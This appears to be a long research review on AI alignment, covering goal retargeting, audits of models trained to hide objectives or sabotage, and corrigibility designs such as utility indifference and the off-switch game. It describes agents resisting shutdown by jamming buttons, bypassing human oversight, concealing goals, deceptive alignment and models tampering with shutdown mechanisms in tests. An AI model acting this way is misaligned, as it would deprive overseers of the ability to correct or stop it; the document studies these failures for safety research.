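Both proposals rely on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which Wentworth set out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). A gear contains a vast number of jostling atoms, but to predict how the rest of the gearbox moves, one needs to know only the angle through which the gear has turned. The hypothesis is that most physical systems have summaries like this, which contain all the information about the system that matters far away. Under the hypothesis, these summaries are also the concepts people use, and many kinds of mind, including AI systems, will learn roughly the same ones.

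Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved a theorem about when one agent's concepts must translate into another's. Take two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, such as two distant regions of a gas at equilibrium. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about them, but each uses a different hidden variable to explain what the two regions have in common. Alice's variable, $\Lambda$, is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

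$$X_1 \perp X_2 \mid \Lambda \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

The first condition is that once $\Lambda$ is known, neither region gives any further information about the other. The second is that either region alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$. Temperature meets both, at least approximately. If Alice's variable is natural, any variable Bob uses is guaranteed to determine it. No other kind of variable has this guarantee. Bob might use all the details of $X_1$, or all the details of $X_2$, as his explanation, so Alice can be sure of a translation only if her variable can be worked out from either one.

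The theorem guarantees less than retargeting needs. It assumes that the two agents already make the same predictions and divide the world into the same parts, and natural variables do not always exist. It also guarantees only that Bob has the information. If he tracks every molecule in one region, he could calculate the temperature, but his world model might not represent it. Anyone who wanted to make temperature the target of Bob's planning would then first have to construct the concept from his variables.

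Commenters on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* objected that people don't share all their concepts. Traditional Polynesian navigators, for example, track the position of a reference island, sometimes an imaginary one, relative to the stars, and Western anthropologists had great trouble understanding what they meant. Another commenter thought that "tree" was more likely to be natural than "justice", which may depend on human instincts with a complicated evolutionary history. Wentworth accepts that different people use different abstractions, but believes that the available abstractions are distinct and don't blend into one another. Someone from a tropical island may have no concept of snow, but on his view two people who both have one won't have slightly different versions of it. This would explain how a person can learn a word from a few examples. His argument is most convincing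 for physical things, while alignment needs concepts like "what the user intends". *The Pointer Resolution Problem* makes the related objection that an AI might have concepts for the things people care about, but very fuzzy ones.

### Concepts that refer to nothing, or stop referring

Even if we could read an AI's concepts perfectly, we would still have to work out which of them a human goal refers to. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth describes an AI that learns what people want by asking them to rank possible worlds based on pictures. People give a low rank to worlds where the pictures show mass graves, but don't notice killings that the pictures leave out. The AI may conclude that people want mass killings kept out of the news. But people care about whether the killings happen, which is a hidden variable in their own world model. The AI has to find whatever that variable corresponds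 to.

The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, if any, the variables in someone's model refer to. Sometimes a variable refers to nothing. For example, a person might want real ghosts to be happy, not just to feel that they are. An AI that adopted this person's world model would make bad predictions, but the wish may have no meaning in a better model. The problem would remain even if the AI had excellent concepts, because the human's model may be the faulty one.

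An AI can run into the same difficulty with its own goal. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and has to keep a region at a certain temperature. The agent defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If it then switches to quantum physics, its new world model may contain no clearly defined atoms, and the goal would no longer determine what the agent should do. de Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

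His suggested remedy is to translate the states of the new model into the old one. Write $U$ for the agent's utility function, which assigns a value to each state of the old model $O_0$, and let $\phi$ translate states of the new model $O_1$ into states of $O_0$, with probabilities where the match is uncertain. The agent then judges new states by

$$U \circ \phi: O_1 \to \mathbb{R}$$

de Blanc chooses $\phi$, along with a translation in the other direction, so that each model can predict as accurately as possible what the other would predict. In his test, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then learns that there are five. The best translation that his program found in ten runs matched the two ends to each other and split the middle position almost equally between the two old middle positions. The agent therefore still wanted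 to stand at the right-hand end, as one would hope.

The corridor is a very easy case. de Blanc knew every state and transition in both models, and he describes the method as ad hoc and too computationally demanding for large ones. With a trained network, researchers would have to extract both models first. Retargeting is vulnerable to shifts in the world model whenever the network keeps learning after its goal is changed. Wentworth says he would want the AI to handle such shifts, since otherwise the target might no longer work.

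### Many drives instead of one goal

Shard theory is a rival account of how trained systems are motivated, in which behaviour comes from many drives, or shards, that different situations activate. Such a system might have a drive to please the user and another to finish the task, with no single goal behind them.

A model with several separate drives instead of a single goal could still have a rich world model. Ruthenis points out that a rule as crude as "if you see bright light, close your eyes" can produce sophisticated behaviour when an abstract concept triggers it instead of a sensation. So the disagreement is mainly over whether there is one goal to replace. If there isn't, researchers would have to find and adjust the drives one by one, or discard them all and train a new decision-maker on the old world model.

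*Is Interpretability All We Need?* suggests a less ambitious option, a detector that gives a warning whenever a language model is simulating a character with dangerous traits. The warning can be ignored if the user asked for a superhero comic, where a supervillain is expected. But if the user asked for help planning a disarmament conference, the system discards the text and starts again. This requires only that the trait be decodable from the model's activations, so it would work whether the model has many drives or one goal.

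### Goals and plans in networks that play games

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Ulisse Mini, Peli Grietzer and colleagues studied a network trained to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top right part of the maze. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right, depending on the layout. They found eleven channels (sets of activations laid out like a map) that tracked the cheese's location. By changing those activations, they could sometimes send the mouse to a square they chose.

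The network stored the cheese's location in a form that people could edit, much as Wentworth hoped. But it stored duplicates of this information in several places, and the researchers had only partial control. The network also seems to have had at least two goals that depended on the situation, as shard theory predicts. The method needed a world model only in the weaker sense, meaning that the network represented the cheese's location and used that representation.

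Planning requires the stronger kind of world model. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush, Stephen Chung and colleagues looked for signs of planning in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares and a bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network had no built-in planner, but linear probes recovered, for individual squares, the direction from which the player would later step onto the square and the direction in which it would push a box off it. When the researchers edited these representations, the network often followed the edited plan.

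*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), by Erik Jenner, Shreyas Kapur and colleagues, reports something similar in the network of Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess program. In positions where the network favored a single line of play, a probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92 percent accuracy. Interfering with the activations for the squares of those future moves was unusually damaging to the network's choice of its next move.

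These results are evidence that networks do more than simply react to the current position, but they are weaker evidence for retargeting. The Sokoban researchers changed how the network pursued its goal, not the goal itself, and the chess study did not identify a stored goal of winning that could be replaced. A network can look ahead and still have its goal built into the heuristics that propose moves, which was Shah's worry.

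Language models also show some evidence of planning. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. They asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of the activation at the end of that line already mentioned "rabbit", before the model had written the second line. The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, turned both versions back into activations and steered the model in the direction of the difference. "Mouse" and "house" then became the most common endings, but the steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. The edit only required the model to represent the planned word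 and use that representation, which is much less than having a goal defined over a world model.

### Audits for hidden objectives

Researchers rarely know what goal a language model has, so they train a model to pursue a chosen goal and see whether auditors can find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that score its answers, and to conceal this. Three of four auditing teams found the goal. The team that failed was the only one limited to the model's ordinary interface, without access to its weights or training data.

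Behaviour alone can reveal a model's goal if the model makes no effort to hide it. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations per model, and a human auditor then had two hours to judge all five models. The human judged all five correctly, although the automated auditor alone had flagged only one saboteur. One model had written in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. The audit did not examine the models' internals, so it did not depend on a world model. The saboteurs mostly behaved normally outside Anthropic's work, so an auditor who tested the wrong situations could have missed them.

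The broadest comparison of methods, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), includes models trained not to confess. It tested 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each trained in varying ways to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. An AI investigator questioned each model, with at most one extra tool at a time, and then made ten guesses. With conversation alone, it found the behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool, which raised this to 58.0 percent, was a black-box method in which a second AI wrote many openings of raw text for the model to continue.

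White-box tools helped with some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent when the researchers had planted the behaviour through documents describing it and used the milder training against confession. With the more robust training, they lowered the rate by three to four points. Part of the trouble was that the investigator did not always follow up on what the tools showed. For a model that cheated on programming tests, one tool showed activity related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking generic questions and never guessed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise during ordinary training. The black-box tools did not require the model to have a world model, and the white-box tools needed only decodable traces of the behaviour. Most of the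 14 behaviours are habits more than goals, so the benchmark gives little evidence about whether anyone could find a goal in Wentworth's sense.

The results for activation descriptions are more encouraging. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave them to AI auditors investigating the model that Marks and colleagues had trained. These auditors found the root cause of its misalignment more often than auditors with other tools, and could do so without seeing the training data. The descriptions also helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. They suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. The useful information was part of the model's representation of its user, which is a modest kind of world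 model. But the descriptions sometimes include false details, so auditors look for recurring themes and check them by other means.

An auditor who finds a planted objective may also be able to suppress it. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a test on one Mistral and one Qwen model. The researchers planted three objectives in each: promoting an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse, advocating Ptolemy's epicycles, and slipping in praise of the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They compared each model's activations with features found in a panel of reference models, and looked for the planted objective in what was left over. Suppressing the features they found there reduced the models' rate of expressing the objectives from 1.000 to 0.000. Suppressing them only while a model was reading the prompt had no effect, even at four times the strength.

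The models clearly used these features, but the success of suppression doesn't show that the features represented a goal. A model that can no longer represent Lunaria Mousse can't promote it, whether the model was pursuing a plan to sell desserts or had merely learned to mention this one. Retargeting would require making the model promote something else just as resourcefully, and the researchers tested only whether the promotion stopped.

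Another approach is to train models to confess. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) tests models that receive a hidden objective in their instructions, such as booking only American Airlines flights even when they cost far more. After the task, an interrogator asks the model whether it had a hidden objective and what it was. Some models also receive a decoy objective, which would explain their suspicious actions without revealing the real one. The method relies on the model being able to report its objective, but researchers don't have to find the objective in its activations or know how it represents the world.

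## Corrigibility and what an agent must represent to accept correction

Even if auditors can't find or replace a model's goal, people may still be reasonably safe if the model lets them stop and fix it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets four conditions for an agent that accepts correction. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, such as a shutdown button, or at least to report the damage. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds other agents, so those agents must be corrigible too.

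Some parts of corrigibility, such as not resisting shutdown, require no world model. But an agent that deliberately repairs a broken shutdown button has to represent the button and whether it works, and an agent that builds only corrigible successors has to predict how they would respond to correction.

Deliberately resisting correction also requires a world model. An agent can pursue almost any goal better if it stays switched on, but this gives it a reason to resist only if it represents its own shutdown and how its actions affect the chance of being shut down. Soares and colleagues say the problem arises only when an agent is general enough to consider options like disabling the shutdown code or talking the programmers out of using it. Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, values each action by assuming the agent will act optimally from then on. The *AGI Safety Literature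 Review* (2018) points out that such an agent effectively ignores the possibility that someone will change its software. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes related designs that treat human intervention as a change inside the agent rather than an event in its environment.

A system that doesn't represent shutdown might still learn to avoid it. A vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dirt, for example, could learn to stay out of the room where people usually switch it off. This would probably stop working if people started using a different room, whereas an agent that represents shutdown can plan around the change. If capable agents must contain world models, as some theorems suggest, it may also become impossible to keep them from representing shutdown. *ShutdownMod* (2026) and Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) report that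 some current models tamper with a shutdown mechanism in tests to finish a task, although clearer instructions can reduce or eliminate this resistance.

### Utility indifference

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. A very capable AI would take control of the explosives or of the person. Armstrong proposes making the AI indifferent to whether the explosives go off, so that it has no reason to interfere.

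Soares and colleagues studied this idea in a model with three steps. The agent takes an action $a_1$, observes whether someone has pressed its shutdown button, and then acts again. Its designers have one utility function for normal work, $U_N$, and another, $U_S$, that rewards shutting down after a press. If the agent simply switches from $U_N$ to $U_S$ when the button is pressed, it has a reason to prevent a press whenever it expects more utility from normal work. If it expects more from shutting down, it has a reason to cause a press, perhaps by misbehaving until somebody presses the button.

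Utility indifference adds a compensating term, $f(a_1)$, to the utility the agent gets after a press:

$$f(a_1) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a_1] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a_1]$$

Suppose a vacuum cleaner expects to collect 10 units of dirt if nobody presses its button, and gets 1 unit of reward for shutting down if someone does. It estimates a 50 percent chance of a press. It could jam the button, which would lose it 1 unit of dirt and reduce the chance of a successful press to 10 percent.

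| | Leave the button alone | Jam the button |
|---|---|---|
| Value without compensation | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 | 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2 |
| Compensation after a press | 10 − 1 = 9 | 9 − 1 = 8 |
| Value with compensation | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (1 + 9) = 10 | 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (1 + 8) = 9 |

The machine jams the button unless it is compensated. Compensation makes a press worth exactly as much to it as no press, so it would gain nothing by changing the odds of a press and would lose a unit of dirt.

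The 10 in this calculation is the machine's forecast of what it would collect if nobody pressed the button, so it comes from the machine's world model. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, say that where the agent's model differs from the truth, the calculation has to use the agent's model. Suppose the designers base the compensation on their own forecast of 10, but the machine expects 14 because it believes there is a dusty cupboard nearby. Leaving the button alone is now worth 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 10 = 12 to the machine. Jamming the button is worth 0.9 × 13 + 0.1 × 9 = 12.6, so the machine jams it, even if there is no cupboard and the designers were right.

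Designers who program an explicit world model and utility function can insert the right term. With a trained network, they would first have to find out what the network expects, which is the kind of information that eliciting latent knowledge is supposed to provide. The timing of the forecast also matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes a version that gives the agent the utility it expects on reaching a situation where someone could press the button. That agent may still avoid such situations, or turn itself into an agent with no button.

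Utility indifference has strange effects even when the agent's forecast is correct. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent just watches the coin, its expected value is 5. But it can also build an arm that presses its own button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected value given no press is 10. The compensation raises the value of a press to 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm. In effect, it plans as if it were certain that nothing will ever press the button, so committing to press it after tails looks like a way to prevent tails.

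The agent also has no reason to make its creations obey. If it writes software for heavy machinery on a building site, it would not accept the slightest inconvenience to make the machinery stop when someone presses the shutdown button. If runaway machinery lowers the value of a shutdown from 1 to −100, the compensation rises from 9 to 110, and the total is still 10. The agent therefore tolerates a press but does nothing to preserve people's ability to shut everything down. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) lists assumptions under which the method does work. One is that the agent and any subagents can still obey, whatever the agent did earlier. Another is that the agent gives every possible human instruction a nonzero probability, which requires it to represent those instructions.

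### The off-switch game

An indifferent agent gains nothing from correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that can benefit from it. The robot tries to maximise value for a human but is unsure how much value its action would have. It can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, which has a value of 0, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

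Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and that the human knows which. The two main options are then worth:

$$\text{act: } 0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-10) = 2$$

$$\text{defer: } 0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$$

Deferring is better because the human will stop a bad action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human chooses rationally, deferring is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

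The 0 in the second line comes from the robot's beliefs about the human. If the robot thinks the human will make the wrong choice with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth $6 - 10e$. This beats acting only if $e$ is below 0.4. A robot that estimates $e$ at 0.5 values deferring at 1, so it bypasses the human. It does this even if the human never makes mistakes, which is when the switch would be most useful. The opposite error is less worrying, since a robot that overrates a careless human may do less good but will leave the human in control.

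Overconfidence about the action has a similar effect. If the robot is 99 percent sure that the action is worth +10, acting is worth 9.8 and deferring to a perfect human is worth 9.9, so the robot bypasses the human if it expects them to err more than 1 percent of the time. Sometimes this is the right choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But a car that mistakes an adult for a toddler would also withhold the off switch from the adult.

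The robot also has to model the human as someone who has preferences, knows something about the action and decides whether to press the off switch accordingly. If it instead assumes that the human presses the switch half the time, whatever the action is worth, it values waiting at 1, half the 2 it expects from acting, and prefers to act. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to arbitrary beliefs and arbitrary patterns of human irrationality, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

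Critics argue that the robot's willingness to defer may not last. As it learns more about what people want, it learns less from someone pressing the off switch, and once it has learned everything it can, it no longer has this reason to defer. The critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates a related problem with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. If it takes every protest as evidence about colour, it will never conclude that people don't want the paperclips. To learn that, it would have to consider it possible from the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that their model assumes the robot can learn only from the human's decision. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn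 what it needs to know, and then decide for itself.

Thorstad thinks the basic idea is more robust than this. His dog wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to, because a request can change a preference. An urgent request to shut down is evidence that carrying on may be catastrophic, and an agent that recognizes this may prefer to stop. This seems right for an agent that cares about human preferences and understands why people make such requests. An agent without that concern and understanding would have no reason to update, and Thorstad accepts that assuming the agent is badly confused or indifferent to human preferences would undercut the argument.

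### What later proposals need the agent to represent

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) makes the most explicit use of a world model. The agent learns a model of the real world, and its designers specify an altered version. The agent then chooses the action that works best in the altered version and performs it in the real world. Holtman uses this method to design a stop button, and a terminal through which people can revise the agent's reward function without giving the agent an incentive to manipulate them. The designers need to know which part of the model to alter, so the method suits agents with an explicit model better than networks whose model, if any, is hidden in their activations.

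*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) uses a setup closer to the off-switch game. The human sends the robot both a shutdown instruction and preferences among the robot's possible actions, so the robot has to represent which actions the human prefers and whether the human wants it to stop.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes deference independent of the agent's opinion of the human. The agent has five utility functions, for deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. Their weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a failure to defer. In the example above, a robot that thinks the human chooses wrongly half the time would still wait for approval, even though it values waiting at 1 and acting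 at 2.

Nayebi's agent needs a model of its surroundings. It holds a probability distribution over hidden states of the world and predicts how its actions will change them. One penalty is the predicted change in the probability that its off switch works. If the agent estimates that probability at 0.95 now and 0.60 after moving a cabinet, the penalty for moving the cabinet is 0.35. If it doesn't foresee that the cabinet will block the switch, there is no penalty.

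Nayebi also proves that small errors in the learned utility functions lead to only a small chance of failure. For a single decision,

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \le C\,(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}} + 4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}}),$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ measures how far the agent's choices fall short of the best ones, $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the error in its learned utility, and $C$ depends on how far apart the weights are. But $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the largest error over all possible histories, not the average error. A function that is accurate in ordinary situations and badly wrong in a rare one gives no useful guarantee. Nayebi describes what remains as the usual machine-learning task of data coverage and generalisation, which is fair, although that is also where much of the difficulty lies.

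In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) asks the agent to represent less about people. He wants agents that prefer one possible future, or trajectory, to another only if shutdown comes at the same time in both. The agent's preferences would then be incomplete. Thornley compares this to someone who picks at random between pistachio and either mint or mint with chocolate chips, but always chooses mint with chips over plain mint. No single scale of value can represent those choices.

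In Thornley's example, a misaligned agent cares only about making paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip and then has a 90 percent chance of immediate shutdown and a 10 percent chance of surviving to make two more. If it resists, it doesn't make the first paperclip, but it has a 90 percent chance of surviving to make the other two. An ordinary maximiser resists, because resisting yields 1.8 paperclips on average and allowing shutdown yields 1.2. Thornley's agent instead compares the options separately for each length of life. If shutdown comes early, allowing it yields 1 paperclip and resisting yields 0. If shutdown comes later, allowing it yields 3 and resisting yields 2. The agent allows shutdown because doing so yields more paperclips in both cases.

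The agent must recognise that either allowing or resisting shutdown could lead to either length of life. Its estimates of the odds can be badly wrong, because the comparison ignores them, and it doesn't need to know what people want or why they press buttons. If it thought that allowing shutdown made shutdown certain and resisting made survival certain, it would choose at random, because the two options would lead to lives of different lengths. Thornley argues that competent agents won't be so certain. The agent must also recognise that resisting would produce fewer paperclips for a given length of life. If it expected resisting to produce more for some length of life, the argument would no longer guarantee that it allows shutdown.

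### Training a model to accept correction

Developers could more simply reward a model for accepting correction and penalise it for resisting, without writing a utility function or finding a representation of the off switch. The model might then obey because of a world model, a habit or a list of familiar phrases. The important question is whether it will also obey requests unlike any in its training.

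Thornley expects developers to try this, but gives four reasons it could fail. The rewards may be wrong, the agent may learn the wrong lesson from the right rewards, nobody can check what it has learned, and it may start working against its trainers partway through. The lesson is also complicated, because what counts as resisting depends on what people want. For example, an assistant is resisting if it avoids shutdown by manipulating its user, but not if it does so by satisfying them. Thornley's own condition may be easier to teach, since it only requires the agent to choose randomly between trajectories of different lengths.

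*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such training generalises. The agents collected coins in small grid worlds, each with a button that delayed shutdown. An agent's reward shrank if it kept choosing the same length of game, and it could not remember its earlier choices, so its best strategy was to choose a length at random and then collect as much as possible in that time. On unseen grids, agents trained with two different algorithms scored 0.75 and 0.77 for randomness, where 1 means choosing each of two lengths half the time. A language model scored 0.96 on unseen descriptions of similar worlds. The results are encouraging, but the worlds were tiny, and the language model only had to pick one of five listed options.

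Thorstad objects that this training makes agents forgo large gains. The trained agent chooses the shorter game about half the time, however many more coins it could collect by delaying shutdown. Cullen and colleagues measure usefulness relative to the length of game an agent chooses, so forgoing these coins doesn't lower its score. They acknowledge that the expected number of coins would better match the ordinary meaning of usefulness, but an agent trained to maximise that would prefer longer games.

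Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár give a formal argument that good behaviour in training need not carry over to new situations. They assume that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that fits the situations the agent has met. In a new situation, for every reward function that favours shutting down, there is an equally likely one that favours a state the agent can keep returning to. With enough such states, shutdown becomes very unlikely. Thorstad finds the assumption implausible for current models. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino snake either, even though it has never met one, because it has learned what theft is. He thinks a model could likewise learn that it should honour shutdown requests.

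Thorstad's reply makes training more promising, but it assumes that obedience would carry over to new situations because the model would use its representation of what a shutdown request is. A model that had only learned to respond to certain phrases might ignore a request in different words. The developers may be relying on this representation even though they don't have to find it.

A richer world model could also make good behaviour in training misleading. A deceptively aligned agent, like the one in Hubinger and colleagues' grid example, could accept every correction in training because it represents what would happen if it refused.

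## Strategies that build a world model or use the AI as a predictor

Developers who train a model to accept correction depend on whatever world model forms during training, which they did not design and mostly can't read. Some researchers would rather have people build the world model. Others would train a system only to predict, hoping it never acquires goals that need correcting.

### Guaranteed safe AI

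*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of proposals for proving that an AI's outputs are safe before anyone acts on them. Each proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically what effects an output would have. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier uses the world model to check the output against the specification, and produces either a proof that the output meets it or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

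Suppose an AI designs DNA sequences for a laboratory to make. The specification might reject any sequence with more than a tiny chance of helping someone produce a pathogen. A sequence is a string of letters, so the verifier can't apply this rule without a model of how molecular structure relates to disease. Without a world model, a proof can cover only the AI's inputs and outputs, not what happens afterwards. The verifier doesn't have to find a world model inside the AI that designed the sequence, so that AI can remain a black box.

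Such a proof is only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple calculation for a policy that someone has proved safe for $n$ steps. If the world model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, then

$$\Pr(\text{safe in reality}) \ge (1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

With an error rate of one in a million per step, a proof covering 1,000 steps guarantees safety with a probability of 99.9 percent. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the probability is about 37 percent. Someone also has to know the error rate, so Dalrymple and colleagues would monitor the system while it runs and hand control to a simpler backup if observations contradict the world model. In a self-driving car, for example, the backup would have to bring the car to a safe stop, because just switching off the controller would be dangerous.

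### Can anyone build a good enough world model?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, Dickson argues, it would be very hard to collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds estimates that the required models of biology would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

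Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this. They note that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells. But a world model can include its own uncertainty and be made deliberately cautious. For example, it can list everything a person might do instead of predicting what they will do, and the verifier can require the output to be safe in every case.

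A critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could do this for human psychology, which a capable AI might learn to exploit. This seems to be the hardest case. With a list of everything a manipulated person might do, the verifier could approve almost nothing, but a shorter list might omit the behaviour that matters. A commenter in the same discussion called run-time monitoring pointless for anyone who had a guarantee. That objection is weaker, because the guarantee depends on the world model being right, and monitoring is a way to check that.

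Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI can be seriously dangerous only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which would mean that accurate world models are possible. This argument is only partly convincing, because a verifier has to rule out every unacceptable result, which is harder than finding the one working plan an attacker needs. An AI might also plan well using a world model that nobody could write down in a form suitable for proofs.

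In *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple described a more limited use. The world model would let someone prove, for example, that the probability of three simultaneous hurricanes is below 1 percent. It would not be a simulator or have to forecast the weather 15 years ahead. The proofs could be too complicated for people to follow, but they would rest on explicit scientific assumptions that many thousands of scientists could audit. Neural networks could contribute if the verifier could limit their errors. For instance, solving the equations for a moving fluid is hard, but measuring how badly a proposed solution violates them is much easier.

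Dalrymple would give a confined superintelligence only problems with a single best answer. A request for a face mask might specify cost, weight and filtration, followed by some 50 tie-breakers, such as having the smoothest possible shape. These would prevent the AI from hiding a message in its choice between equally good designs. He estimates that such tasks generate 5 to 12 percent of GDP, which is a lot of useful work, but most of the economy would still need some other safety method.

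The largest test of the approach is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It originally aimed to show that powerful AI could work behind a "gatekeeper" that released only verified outputs, and to build support for requiring such gatekeepers. According to Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the programme changed because AI advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers became less likely. ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised AI systems to general tools for modelling and verification. Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director. The programme is due to end in late 2027, when Dalrymple expects the first useful tools for world modelling.

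By December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page listed eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million in funding. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Software is a good place to start because the "world" is mostly a program and some assumptions about what attackers can do. Success would be valuable but would not answer Dickson's objection about biology. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified software but says it is no substitute for work on AI safety.

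### Scientist AI

LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, wants to train a system to model the world without giving it any stake in what happens. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, call the design Scientist AI. Its core is a predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true. Given a statement $y$ and a context $x$, it should approximate the probability that an ideal reasoner would assign after starting from a prior $P_0$ and seeing the training data $D$:

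$$Q(y \mid x) \approx P_0(y \mid x, D)$$

The training data would separate facts from claims. Measurements and checked proofs would count as facts, while most text would be recorded as something a particular person said. To explain why someone wrote that a drug works, the predictor would have to consider whether it does work, along with other explanations such as error or dishonesty. If many people say the Earth is flat, the best explanation is that they share a false belief. People could then ask the predictor whether the drug works, rather than what an author would write about it.

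For harder questions, a component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements that people can read, much as a mathematician might sketch a proof before judging a conjecture. The predictor assigns probabilities to these statements too, and the system averages over them to reach its answer. An explanation that sounds good but doesn't support its conclusion should make the probabilities inconsistent, which training penalises.

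The main safety condition is that training never rewards the predictor for what its answers cause. The predictor can forecast that publishing a prediction of a bank run would start one, but training gives it no incentive to cause or prevent the run. Before any answer is released, separate code uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing it would raise the risk of harm compared with withholding it. If the increase is too large, the code withholds the answer.

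Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor anyway:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

To find $R$, they group the possible predictors before training by how well each does on the training objective. $R$ is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group, and $C$ is the most that training could multiply this fraction. If one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training made such predictors a thousand times more common, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

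The argument depends on both numbers being small, and Bengio and colleagues argue that they are without measuring either. They consider only harms that require the predictor to underestimate danger repeatedly, in a coordinated way. A random predictor would rarely do this, and training contains no signal that directly favours it. But errors can be coordinated because they have a common cause, such as a hidden goal, and they are then much more likely than the same number of independent errors. Bengio and colleagues reply that the dangerous pattern of answers is rare whatever produces it. This is plausible for randomly chosen predictors, but whether it holds for large trained networks is an empirical question.

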